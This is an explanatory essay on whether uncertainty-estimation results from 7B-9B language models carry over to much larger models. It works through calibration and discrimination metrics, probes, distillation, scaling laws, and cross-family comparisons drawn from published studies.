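# Do uncertainty results from 7B to 9B language models hold for much larger ones?

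## What is measured, and why so often on models of 7B to 9B parameters?

Uncertainty quantification (UQ) for language models means estimating numerically how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its false answers read as smoothly as its true ones. If the estimates are reliable, a system can withhold doubtful answers, send them to a person, or look up the information elsewhere.

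A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. An "8B" model has eight billion of them. Meta released Llama 3.1 in three sizes, 8B, 70B and 405B (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Researchers have developed and tested many UQ methods only on models of about 7B to 9B, but people who might use them often work with models ten or fifty times as large. A result transfers if it still holds at the larger size.

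### Four kinds of signal

A UQ method computes its number from an uncertainty signal. Researchers use four main kinds of signal, which differ in what they require of the model.

Before it writes each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) turns these probabilities into a confidence score for a whole answer. It multiplies the probabilities of the answer's n tokens and takes the nth root, so that length alone does not lower the score. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a confidence of 0.71. P(True) also uses token probabilities. The researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads off the probability of the token "True".

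Repeated sampling measures uncertainty by how much a model's answers to the same question disagree. The answers can differ because the model draws its tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Semantic entropy, a widely used version, groups answers that mean the same thing before measuring disagreement. None of these methods can detect self-consistent errors, in which the model gives a wrong answer with the same meaning in every sample.

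Verbalized confidence is the confidence expressed in the words or numbers of a model's output. Researchers may prompt the model for a number between 0 and 100, or use a second model to rate hedging words such as "probably" and "might" in the answer.

At every layer, a language model computes a long vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from hidden states whether an answer is correct. It is trained on answers labelled right or wrong. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) illustrate why one might examine hidden states. On one maths question, a model with half a billion parameters gave sampled answers that agreed on a wrong result, yet its hidden state lay near a direction that the researchers associate with uncertainty.

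### Calibration and discrimination

A signal can be good in two different ways. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers: of all answers with confidence 0.8, about 80% should be right. Its usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts answers into groups by confidence (Tao and colleagues use ten), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

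ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the m-th group, |Bₘ| is the number of answers in it, and n is the total number of answers. A lower value is better, and zero is perfect.

Discrimination is how well a signal ranks correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of its absolute values. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

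Suppose a model answers six questions. Its four correct answers have confidence 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and its two wrong answers have 0.8 and 0.5. That makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. A pair scores one point if the correct answer has higher confidence and half a point if the two are tied. The two correct answers at 0.9 score four points in total, the one at 0.8 scores one and a half, and the one at 0.6 scores one. AUROC is therefore 6.5/8, or 0.81. Mean confidence is 0.75 and accuracy is 4/6, or 0.67, so the model is slightly overconfident on average.

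Squaring every confidence keeps the answers in the same order, because the confidences lie between 0 and 1, so AUROC stays at 0.81. But mean confidence drops to 0.585, and the same six answers now look underconfident. ECE, in which overconfidence in one group of answers cannot cancel underconfidence in another, goes from 0.28 to 0.26, though neither value means much with so few answers. Conversely, a signal that gave all six answers a confidence of two thirds would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but useless for finding the wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.5.

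Real models show the same split. In *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) tested temperature scaling, which divides the scores behind a model's probabilities by one constant fitted on separate data. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods, this cut the ECE of Mistral 7B from 0.241 to 0.057 but left its AUROC at 0.554. The model's confidence came much closer to its accuracy, but was still barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

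Which property matters depends on the use. A system that discards the least certain fifth of its answers needs only discrimination, but a reader who takes "90% sure" at face value needs calibration.

ECE depends on accuracy, as Abbasli and colleagues point out, and on how the researcher groups the answers. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, its ECE is 0.4 when half its answers are right and 0.05 when 85% are. A larger model that answers more questions correctly can therefore look much better calibrated even if it expresses confidence in the same way.

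### Memory, samples and access

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in the memory of one or more graphics processors (GPUs). At the common precision of 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights of an 8B model fill about 16 GB, those of a 70B model 140 GB and those of a 405B model 810 GB. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory. An 8B model fits on one H100 with most of the memory to spare, while Llama-3 70B needs two, according to Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026). The developers of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, describe a set-up of 16 H100s across two machines for the uncompressed Llama 3.1 405B.

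Quantization reduces the memory needed by storing each parameter in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the weights of the 70B model take 35 GB, according to Harvard Edge. But Tao and colleagues list quantization among the factors that influence the quality of uncertainty estimates, so comparing a full-precision 8B model with a quantized 70B one mixes the effects of size and precision.

Repeated sampling multiplies the computation needed for each question. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, generated one final answer and 20 further samples per question, or 21 answers where an ordinary accuracy test needs one. In a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the parameter count, so 21 answers from a 405B model take about as much computation as a thousand answers of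 the same length from an 8B model. Smaller experiments are already slow. *SeSE* (2025), which proposes a sampling-based measure, reports 2 to 24 hours of generation per scenario on two 96 GB cards.

Even with a larger budget, outside researchers cannot record what happens inside a closed model, because it runs on its developer's servers and they see only what the developer chooses to return. They can make those recordings on an open model, whose weights anyone can download.

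| Signal | What the researcher needs from the model | Answers generated per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the output tokens | One |
| Repeated sampling | Text; some versions also use token probabilities | Many (20 extra in Xia and colleagues) |
| Verbalized confidence | Text | One |
| Probes | Hidden states, and so open weights, plus labelled answers for training | One |

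Many closed models return no token probabilities, and others return only some. Abbasli and colleagues note that for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, researchers can get log probabilities only for the tokens in the answer and for the 20 most likely candidates at each position. That is enough for the confidence formula of Tao and colleagues, but not for the entropy of the whole next-token distribution, which in Llama 3.1 covers a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Some measures that work on a small open model therefore can't be computed exactly on a large closed one.

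The same constraints also limit studies that include large models. Tao and colleagues compared 80 models from 0.6B to 671B parameters, but left out two of the four families of methods: repeated sampling, partly because it requires generating several answers per question, and methods based on hidden states, because real deployments do not expose them. Their comparison therefore covers token probabilities and verbalized confidence at large sizes, but not semantic entropy or probes.

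### The habit in recent papers

Researchers often use models of 7B to 9B parameters because they run on one or two GPUs, allow access to their internals, and can still answer reasonable questions. Abbasli and colleagues chose Mistral 7B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B as their main open models. Their larger models include GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, which come from a different developer and were trained differently. A difference between the small and large models in that benchmark might therefore come from size or from training, and they name instruction tuning as a confounder. For GPT-5.2, they report only verbalized confidence.

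Xia and colleagues evaluated twelve methods on five datasets, but used only one model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. In their limitations section, they mention missing detail on some methods, methods they did not test, and literature outside their scope, but not their reliance on a single model. Measures that compare the meanings of sampled answers did best on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but poorly on the much harder SimpleQA, where P(True) and asking the model for its confidence did better. If changing the questions can change the ranking of methods for the same model, a ranking from one model is weak evidence about another that finds different questions hard.

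*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) says openly that computing constraints kept it from testing models above 12B parameters, and points instead to its breadth, with five models, four datasets and eleven estimators. Breadth trades off against model size, since every added dataset means another round of sampling on every model, which is more feasible with small models.

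Another practice is to do the main work on small models and add one large model as a check. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) uses models such as Gemma 3 at 4B and 12B and Qwen3 at 4B and 30B, and adds Qwen2.5 at 72B in an appendix. From the 72B results, the authors conclude that their method also applies to larger models. The check is useful because the method could have failed it, but one model from an older series is not enough to establish a trend with size or to show that another 72B model would behave the same way.

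*Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Moore, Roberts and Watson, 2025) makes a modest case for extending small-model results to larger models. It uses "inference-time uncertainty" for measures that need only the token probabilities at the moment of answering, with no extra generations. These measures take little enough computation to run constantly beside a deployed model. The study tested Llama models of 1B, 3B and 8B and two versions of Mistral 7B. Each was tested as a base model, trained only to predict the next token, and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. All ten models ran on one A100 card with 40 GB of memory. The weights of a 70B model at 16 bits would need three and a half times that much.

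They first gave the models 2,998 multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys and tested whether a model was more uncertain where people disagreed more. Nine measures, all forms of entropy, correlated with human disagreement at 0.5 or above in every model. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the options. It is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all are equally likely. They then tested the nine measures on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions with known answers. Choice entropy, which uses only the probabilities of the answer letters, was clearly the best of the nine. It showed a mild to moderate correlation with correctness in nearly all models and subjects.

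In their limitations section, Moore and colleagues state that they lacked the computing resources to test models above 8B. They add that the best measures showed no apparent dependence on model size, and they ask for tests on significantly larger models. The lack of apparent size dependence is weaker evidence than it may seem.

Their paper uses the word "calibration" in a looser sense. They test whether uncertainty varies with correctness, which is closer to discrimination, and they report no ECE. They find no dependence on size, but that leaves open whether confidence would match accuracy at 70B.

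The range of model sizes is also narrow, and results vary within it. In Llama 1B, choice entropy correlated only weakly with correctness on every subject, which the authors attribute to the model being too weak for the task. They also compared the distribution of a model's answers with that of the correct answers, and measured how much larger the gap is when the model is uncertain than when it is certain. For choice entropy, this difference grows with size in the Llama base models, from 0.055 at 1B to 0.150 at 3B and 0.217 at 8B. In the instruction-tuned versions it is 0.093, 0.031 and 0.098, with no consistent trend. Three sizes are too few to show which pattern would continue in larger models.

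The models also differed in post-training, not only in size. In the instruction-tuned version of the older Mistral 7B, higher uncertainty was weakly associated with correct answers rather than incorrect ones on every measure except choice entropy. Its base model, which has the same number of parameters, did not show this reversal. In a sample of ten models, a post-training effect this large could hide an effect of size or be mistaken for one.

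Moore and colleagues acknowledge that using multiple-choice questions further narrows their finding, a limitation common in the field. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) observes that UQ experiments usually involve trivia and similar tasks that can be fully answered in a word or short phrase, whereas a large model in ordinary use writes far longer answers.

Llama 3.1 405B has about fifty times as many parameters as an 8B model, and the largest open model in the comparison by Tao and colleagues has 671B. Part of that growth comes from mixture-of-experts designs, which send each token through only some of the parameters, so the total count overstates the computation per token. Developers do not disclose the size of most closed frontier models. Abbasli and colleagues list GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Authors who apply 7B to 9B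 results to such models often argue that large and small models share an architecture and a training method.

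## Does similar architecture and training justify the extrapolation?

The case for carrying a result from an 8B model over to a much larger one runs as follows:

1. Developers build large models on the same transformer design as small ones.
2. They train both by the same procedures.
3. That design and that training produce the uncertainty signals.
4. Therefore the signals behave alike in small and large models.

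Researchers seldom write out all four steps. Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, describe a "silent assumption" that Llama-2-7B behaves like Llama-2-70B, "just smaller and faster". They have in mind a company that has validated a large model and wants to replace it with a small one, but researchers who extrapolate from small models to large ones rely on the same assumption. Moore and colleagues come close to stating it explicitly when they remark on the lack of "apparent size dependence" in their results.

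Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025) make a similar statement outside the uncertainty literature. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*, they compared three optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training, on 2.7B-parameter models. They think it "unlikely that the findings would change for models twice or three times the size", but give no assurance for 70B models.

Some researchers do not extrapolate to much larger models at all. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) tests probes on models under 7B and leaves whether the methods work at 70B and above as an open empirical question. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tests probes on models from 117M to 7B parameters and cites its result for one of the larger models, Pythia-6.9B, as evidence that extrapolating even from one large model to another is unsafe.

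### What "behave alike" could mean

The conclusion covers at least five different claims, and the premises support them unequally.

Some results are specific scores, such as an AUROC of 0.80 for semantic entropy on a set of trivia questions. Two models can share every design decision and still have different scores, because the score also depends on how many questions each model gets right and which ones.

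A claim about the direction of an effect is easier to extrapolate than a claim about its size. "Wrong answers have lower token probabilities than right ones, on average" can hold for a larger model even if all the numbers change. Next-token training also gives a reason to expect this at every size, because it penalizes a model for putting high probability on a continuation that turns out to be wrong, regardless of parameter count.

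The ranking of methods is harder to extrapolate to larger models. "P(True) beats semantic entropy" compares two scores, which may change with model size at different rates. The same questions are easier for a larger model, so changing the model may reorder the methods, much as switching from TriviaQA to SimpleQA did for Xia and colleagues.

Researchers also fit thresholds, temperatures, layer choices and probes to a particular model. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained probes on every layer of models from 1B to 14B parameters. The most informative layers were between one half and three quarters of the way through the network, regardless of model size. That pattern could hold in a larger model, but the fitted values and probes do not carry over. The best probe among the Llama base models used layer 18 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B.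 The 70B version has 80 layers, so the same relative depth would be layer 45. The probe also cannot take the 70B model's hidden state as input, because it has 4,096 weights, one for each number in the 8B model's hidden state, and the 70B model's hidden state has 8,192 numbers.

A mathematical guarantee is different again, because it may not need the argument at all. Conformal prediction is a method that gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The researcher takes n questions with known answers and computes, for each, a score that is high when the model finds the correct answer implausible. To allow an error rate of α, the researcher uses as a cutoff the k-th smallest score, where

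k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With 999 questions and an error rate of 0.1, the cutoff is the 900th smallest score. For a new question, the set contains every option that scores at or below the cutoff, and it includes the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α.

The proof requires that the new question and the earlier ones be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no special order. It assumes nothing about the model, including its architecture, so it also applies to a 405B model. The researcher still has to compute a new cutoff from the larger model's scores, and the guarantee does not limit how many options each set contains. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) applies such sets mainly to models of 6B to 14B. The sets contained the true answer with high probability, but the models' ranking by accuracy differed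 from their ranking by uncertainty. On one task, InternLM-7B was 19 percentage points more accurate than MPT-7B but also more uncertain.

### Do large and small models share an architecture?

A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. As Liang and colleagues describe it, every layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Both add their output to the hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state h into probabilities for the next token:

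p(next token) = softmax(W · norm(h))

The function norm rescales h, the matrix W converts it to one score per token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Probes use a hidden state, and token-probability methods use the formula's output. Repeated sampling draws answers from that output, and a stated confidence is also a string of tokens drawn from it. All four kinds of signal therefore exist in a transformer of any size. But the formula doesn't determine the values of h and W, which come from training.

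Models within a family have broadly similar architectures, but the larger ones are deeper and wider. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the 8B, 70B and 405B models have 32, 80 and 126 layers, and hidden states of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 numbers. For methods that read several layers, the extra depth raises the question of how many to read. Reading five layers worked well for the compact models in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, but the paper leaves open how many a deeper network would need.

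Across model families, parameter count is a poor guide to depth and width. DeepSeek-V3 has 671B parameters but uses about 37B per token because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which selects only a few of its alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, for each token. It has 61 layers and a hidden state of 7,168 numbers, so it is shallower and narrower than Llama 3.1 70B. Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick both use 17B parameters per token but differ in total size because they have different numbers of experts. Rai and colleagues left them out of their comparison because they regarded this as a difference in architecture rather than scale. Liang and colleagues list further variants in current models, including several forms of attention that share or compress what the heads store.

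The shared design supports the claim that a signal will be available in a larger model. It gives much less support to claims about a particular layer or vector. For most closed models, outsiders cannot check whether the design is shared.

### Do developers train them alike?

The second premise is weaker because developers often use a large model to train smaller models in the same family, a technique called distillation. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in a text. In distillation, it can instead learn to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to all possible next tokens. This changes the training target for the small model's probabilities, from which most uncertainty signals derive.

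Google trained its Gemma 2 models differently by size. According to its technical report (2024), the 2B and 9B models learned from a teacher model, while the 27B model learned from text directly. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that Alibaba pretrained all its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens but used different post-training for larger and smaller models. The 32B model and the 235B mixture-of-experts model went through four stages that included reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from rewards for good ones. The models from 0.6B to 14B learned mainly from the outputs and probabilities of those two larger models.

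Meta pretrained the 8B, 70B and 405B models of Llama 3.1 directly on text. In post-training, it found that the 8B and 70B models improved at coding when trained on data generated by the 405B model, but the 405B model did not improve when trained on its own data.

Even where the method is the same, small models usually see far more text relative to their size.

| Family | Smaller model, tokens per parameter | Larger model, tokens per parameter | Difference in method |
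|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B: about 290 | 70B: about 29 | None reported in pretraining |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: about 1,900 | 405B: about 39 | Some post-training data from the 405B model |
| Gemma 2 | 9B: about 890 | 27B: about 480 | Distillation in pretraining for the 9B model |
| Qwen3 | 8B: about 4,500 | 32B: about 1,100 | Distillation in post-training for the 8B model, reinforcement learning for the 32B |

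These differences affect studies that compare sibling models to isolate the effect of size. Tao and colleagues do this with Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B, which they describe as "trained under similar conditions". That description is fair for pretraining, but a difference between the post-trained 14B and 32B models could come from size or from the change in post-training method.

Moore et al. and Cohen et al. both compare the 1B and 3B models of Llama 3.2 with Llama 3.1 8B and find little effect of size. Meta made the two smaller models by removing parts of the 8B model, and then trained them partly on the output probabilities of the 8B and 70B models. Some of the similarity may come from this process, and that part would tell us little about a 405B model that learned from text directly.

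Distillation could help or hurt transfer. A student trained to imitate its teacher's probabilities might also acquire some of the teacher's uncertainty, which would make results from the student more likely to hold for that teacher. But the student might also learn to reproduce confident probabilities for facts it has no room to store. Knowing that the two models share training is not enough to tell which effect is larger.

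### A family that comes close to meeting the premises

Llama 2 is a better test because Meta trained its 7B, 13B and 70B models separately from scratch on the same two trillion tokens. Rai and colleagues chose it after finding that most other families covered too narrow a range of sizes, mixed training protocols or documented their data less clearly. The match is still imperfect because, of these three models, only the 70B uses grouped-query attention, a variant of attention that uses less memory.

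The researchers fine-tuned each model for two classification tasks. In natural language inference, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In paraphrase identification, it predicts whether two questions mean the same thing. The researchers used the probability of the predicted class as the model's confidence.

| Model | Inference: accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Paraphrase: accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
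|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 85.5% | 84.9% | 0.013 | 89.0% | 90.4% | 0.014 |
| 13B | 88.3% | 83.2% | 0.055 | 89.1% | 90.7% | 0.017 |
| 70B | 91.1% | 80.2% | 0.110 | 92.3% | 92.1% | 0.005 |

On the inference task, the larger models were more accurate but less confident, and the 70B model's ECE was eight times the 7B model's. On the paraphrase task, the 70B model was the best calibrated. Someone who had tested only the 7B model would have predicted good calibration at 70B on both tasks, but would have been wrong about the inference task.

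A confidence threshold fitted to the 7B model would also have failed on the 70B model. Suppose an operator accepts every answer on the inference task with confidence of at least 0.9 and sends the rest to a person. The operator would accept 53% of the 7B model's answers but only 32% of the 70B model's, although the 70B model makes fewer mistakes.

The direction of the size effect also depends on the metric. On the inference task, the Brier score improved from 0.220 at 7B to 0.170 at 70B, while ECE got worse. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome. Unlike ECE, it also rewards a model for separating right answers from wrong ones.

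Rai and colleagues tested the idea of a shared mechanism more directly by using two common methods, LIME and SHAP, to estimate which three words mattered most to each prediction. They measured overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two lists, so one shared word gives 0.2 and two give 0.5. The average overlap between the 7B and 70B models on the inference task was 0.19 with LIME and 0.34 with SHAP. The two models had apparently learned to rely on different words despite being the same kind of network, though both methods are known to be unstable.

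The experiment tested all three models only at 4-bit precision and only on classification tasks, which provide little evidence about free-form answers. The researchers also fine-tuned the models with the same learning rate, though a rate that suits one size may not suit another. The results still show that models with shared pretraining don't always have similar calibration.

### Which questions the model gets wrong

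Even if larger models have similar architecture and training, it does not follow that the uncertainty results hold for them, because every score in this field compares a signal with the model's errors. A larger model makes different errors, and that alone can change the score.

Suppose a small model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, with confidence 0.9. It gets 30 obscure questions wrong with confidence 0.4, because it has learned little about them. It gets the other 10, which are misleading, wrong with confidence 0.9, because it has learned a common misconception. Its AUROC is 0.88 and its ECE is 0.15.

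Now suppose a larger model learns 25 of the 30 obscure facts and answers those questions correctly with confidence 0.9. Its answers to all other questions, and its confidence in them, stay the same. Accuracy rises from 60% to 85%. ECE improves to 0.025, but AUROC drops to 0.67 because the model now makes most of its remaining errors with high confidence.

If the larger model had learned the 10 misleading questions instead, its AUROC would have been 1. The AUROC depends on what the extra parameters allow the model to learn, which the architecture does not determine. Methods based on repeated sampling have the same problem if self-consistent errors make up a larger share of mistakes as models grow.

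*On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) reports overconfidence in models of all sizes. Expected calibration error fell to around 0.1 in models of at least 70B, but most of the improvement came from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. That kind of calibration gain disappears when the larger model is given harder questions.

When Tao and colleagues used a second model to rate the hedging in answers, the usual AUROC advantage of larger models was partly reversed. The smaller models often failed to follow the instructions, and the second model rated those outputs as highly uncertain. Many of them were also wrong, which inflated the smaller models' AUROC. The ratings were picking up failures to follow instructions, which become rarer as models improve.

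*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Correcting for accuracy would therefore not be enough to predict a larger model's calibration scores.

### Extrapolations that do work

Developers do predict some properties of large models from small ones. The best-known case is the loss, the quantity that pretraining minimizes, which is low when a model gives high probability to the actual next token. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind described it with this formula:

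L(N, D) = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that scaling cannot remove, and A, B, a and b are constants estimated from data. The researchers used more than 400 training runs, with models from 70M to over 16B parameters, and then trained a 70B model based on the results.

Meta planned Llama 3.1 405B in a similar way, using test models from 40M to 16B parameters. To forecast benchmark accuracy, its researchers needed a second curve relating loss to accuracy. The final model did slightly better than they predicted.

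A study of models between 7B and 9B has almost no such curve to extend. If a researcher measures AUROC at 7B and 9B, with an error of 0.01 each time, and draws a straight line through the results against the logarithm of model size, the error at 405B is about 0.22, nearly half the distance between chance and perfect ranking. With models of 0.6B and 32B instead, it would be about 0.02. Both figures assume that the trend is a straight line, which two points cannot test. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) proposes an empirical scaling law for output uncertainty, but fitting such a law also requires measurements at many sizes.

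Loss is also unusually easy to predict because training minimizes it directly and it is averaged over an enormous number of tokens. AUROC on a question set is not a training target, nor is it an average over that many tokens.

Results from a small model sometimes hold for a large one. Schlotthauer and colleagues needed good learning rates, the step sizes an optimizer uses, for models with 2.7B parameters. They searched for them on models with 50M parameters, less than a fiftieth of the size, and used the results unchanged. This worked because they applied Maximal Update Parametrization, a set of rules for scaling a network's initial values and learning rates with its width. Theory predicts that under these rules the best settings stay the same as the network gets wider. The researchers also checked this prediction for two of their three optimizers, at five widths from 128 to 2,048.

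Without such rules, even the learning rate does not carry over between models of different sizes that share an architecture. Meta used peak rates of 0.0003 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.00015 for 70B and 0.00008 for 405B. Schlotthauer and colleagues note that the rules do not cover weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small. They relied on a roughly fiftyfold increase in size where they had a theory and tests at several widths. For their comparison of optimizers, where they had neither, they were willing to extrapolate only two or three times beyond the size they had tested.

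### How much agreement between families adds

A defender of small-model studies can argue that shared architecture and training are evidence, though not proof, that the results hold for larger models. A result found in models from several developers, who used different data and post-training, is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The models' shared design is then a plausible explanation for the result, and so a reason to expect it in larger models with the same design.

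This reply is partly convincing. Testing ten model families at 8B still covers only one size, but models of the same size can differ greatly in what they know. If a result holds in both weak and strong 8B models, it holds even though those models get different questions wrong. That addresses the main gap in the argument better than pointing again to similar architecture would.

Similar architecture and training may well justify extrapolating the layer result of Cohen and colleagues. They found the most informative layers past the middle of the network in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, over a fourteenfold range of sizes. A researcher could reasonably start looking there in a 70B model, as long as they then check the other layers.

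The effect of model size can differ between families, though. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) reports that its token-probability measure worked better in Gemma-2B than in Gemma-7B, but in the Falcon family it worked better in the larger model. Separate studies of the two families would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the effect of size.

When model families agree, it is therefore more likely that a signal will still exist in larger models and that an effect will have the same direction, particularly if the increase in size is modest. Agreement does not justify extrapolating a specific ECE, threshold or probe, because these already vary between models of the same size. It is only weak evidence that the ranking of methods will hold, unless the families also cover a wide range of accuracy.

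## What happens to scores and method rankings when many model sizes are compared?

Tao and colleagues made the widest comparison by size, testing 80 models of 0.6B to 671B parameters on MMLU-Pro. This benchmark has 12,032 multiple-choice questions with up to ten options each, in subjects from maths and physics to law and history. They used a single prompt to ask each model for a short explanation, an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and to tell it to hedge its wording if it was unsure. They took three measures of confidence from the same response: the token probabilities, the stated number, and a second model's rating of the hedging words. The token probabilities cover the whole response, so that score partly reflects how predictable the wording of the explanation is.

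### Scores by size

The study includes two series with a wide range of sizes, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. These are their results with reasoning mode off, because reasoning has a large effect of its own.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE: token probabilities | ECE: stated number | ECE: hedging | AUROC: token probabilities | AUROC: stated number | AUROC: hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 24.8% | 0.579 | 0.663 | 0.356 | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.763 |
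| Qwen3 1.7B | 39.9% | 0.539 | 0.499 | 0.337 | 0.616 | 0.584 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.9% | 0.418 | 0.370 | 0.328 | 0.654 | 0.691 | 0.743 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.7% | 0.363 | 0.320 | 0.299 | 0.572 | 0.712 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63.2% | 0.292 | 0.266 | 0.247 | 0.700 | 0.704 | 0.723 |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.7% | 0.149 | 0.228 | 0.218 | 0.688 | 0.689 | 0.705 |
| Qwen3 235B | 72.8% | 0.190 | 0.193 | 0.188 | 0.704 | 0.727 | 0.732 |
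| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9% | 0.366 | 0.361 | 0.334 | 0.539 | 0.599 | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.0% | 0.215 | 0.282 | 0.253 | 0.565 | 0.638 | 0.718 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.2% | 0.153 | 0.165 | 0.183 | 0.615 | 0.712 | 0.729 |

Larger models generally did better, and the smallest were close to chance on token probabilities and stated numbers. The smallest models had a high AUROC for hedging, but this is partly an artefact of how the second model rates badly formatted answers.

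In Qwen3, discrimination stops improving early. The AUROC of the stated number rises from 0.526 at 0.6B to 0.712 at 8B, then stays between 0.689 and 0.727 up to 235B. Tao and colleagues conclude that gains level off and that Qwen3 8B is competitive with the larger Qwen3 models. By contrast, Llama 3.1's AUROC for the stated number rises with both increases in model size and reaches 0.712 only at 405B.

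ECE keeps falling as models grow in both series, but much of the drop comes from higher accuracy. If a model is overconfident in every confidence group, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For confidence stated as a number, that sum is 0.91 for Qwen3 0.6B, 0.91 for 8B and 0.92 for 235B. The larger models apparently stated about the same confidence as the smaller ones and were right more often.

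A result from a single 8B model may not hold for other sizes in the same family. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.654 in Qwen3 4B and 0.700 in Qwen3 14B, but only 0.572 in Qwen3 8B. A version of the 8B model with 8-bit weights scored 0.571, so the dip is unlikely to be a fluke of one run. Researchers who tested only Qwen3 8B would have thought token probabilities nearly useless, though they worked moderately well in the 4B and 14B models.

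High accuracy did not guarantee good uncertainty estimates. Tao and colleagues list Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4.1 among the accurate models with poor token-probability estimates. The results clearly support this for Llama. Its AUROC of 0.615 was no better than that of Qwen3 1.7B, which got far fewer questions right. The evidence for GPT-4.1 is mixed. It had 79% accuracy and a middling AUROC of 0.684, but its ECE of 0.074 was among the lowest in the study, although Tao and colleagues describe it as elevated.

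Their example of the opposite, a model with good uncertainty estimates despite moderate accuracy, is also doubtful. They give the accuracy of Qwen3 235B in reasoning mode as 67%, but report 88% in their full results, among the highest of the 80 models.

The models were also not all scored on the same questions, because the researchers dropped responses from which they could not extract an answer or a confidence. They dropped 17% on average, and as many as 5,000 for Qwen3 0.6B. To check the effect, they scored GPT-4.1 mini on random subsets of the exam and found that results were stable when a subset had at least half the questions. But the responses dropped for a small model are not a random subset. If the model fails to follow the format mainly on hard questions, its score on the rest is too favourable and the benefit of size looks smaller than it is.

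### Why comparisons between families mislead

Models of about the same size differ greatly in this study. These are the AUROCs of the stated number for five models of 7B to 9B:

| Model | AUROC of the stated number |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (v0.1) | 0.495 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.546 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.599 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.642 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.712 |

The range is 0.217. Going from 8B to 405B within Llama 3.1 adds only 0.113.

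A researcher who compares one small model with one large one could therefore find that size helps, makes no difference or does harm, depending on the pair. Llama 3.1 405B scores much higher than Mistral 7B but the same as Qwen3 8B, at 0.712. Llama 3.1 70B scores lower than Qwen3 8B, at 0.638. These models come from different developers, were released up to two years apart, and differ in data and post-training. A single pair cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effect of parameter count.

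A series of models from one family is better evidence because the developer, the vocabulary and most of the training data stay the same. Even so, Alibaba post-trained the larger Qwen3 models differently from the smaller ones, and Tao and colleagues ran the 235B model only with 8-bit weights. They found that such compression usually changed scores by less than 5%, so it matters less than the other differences.

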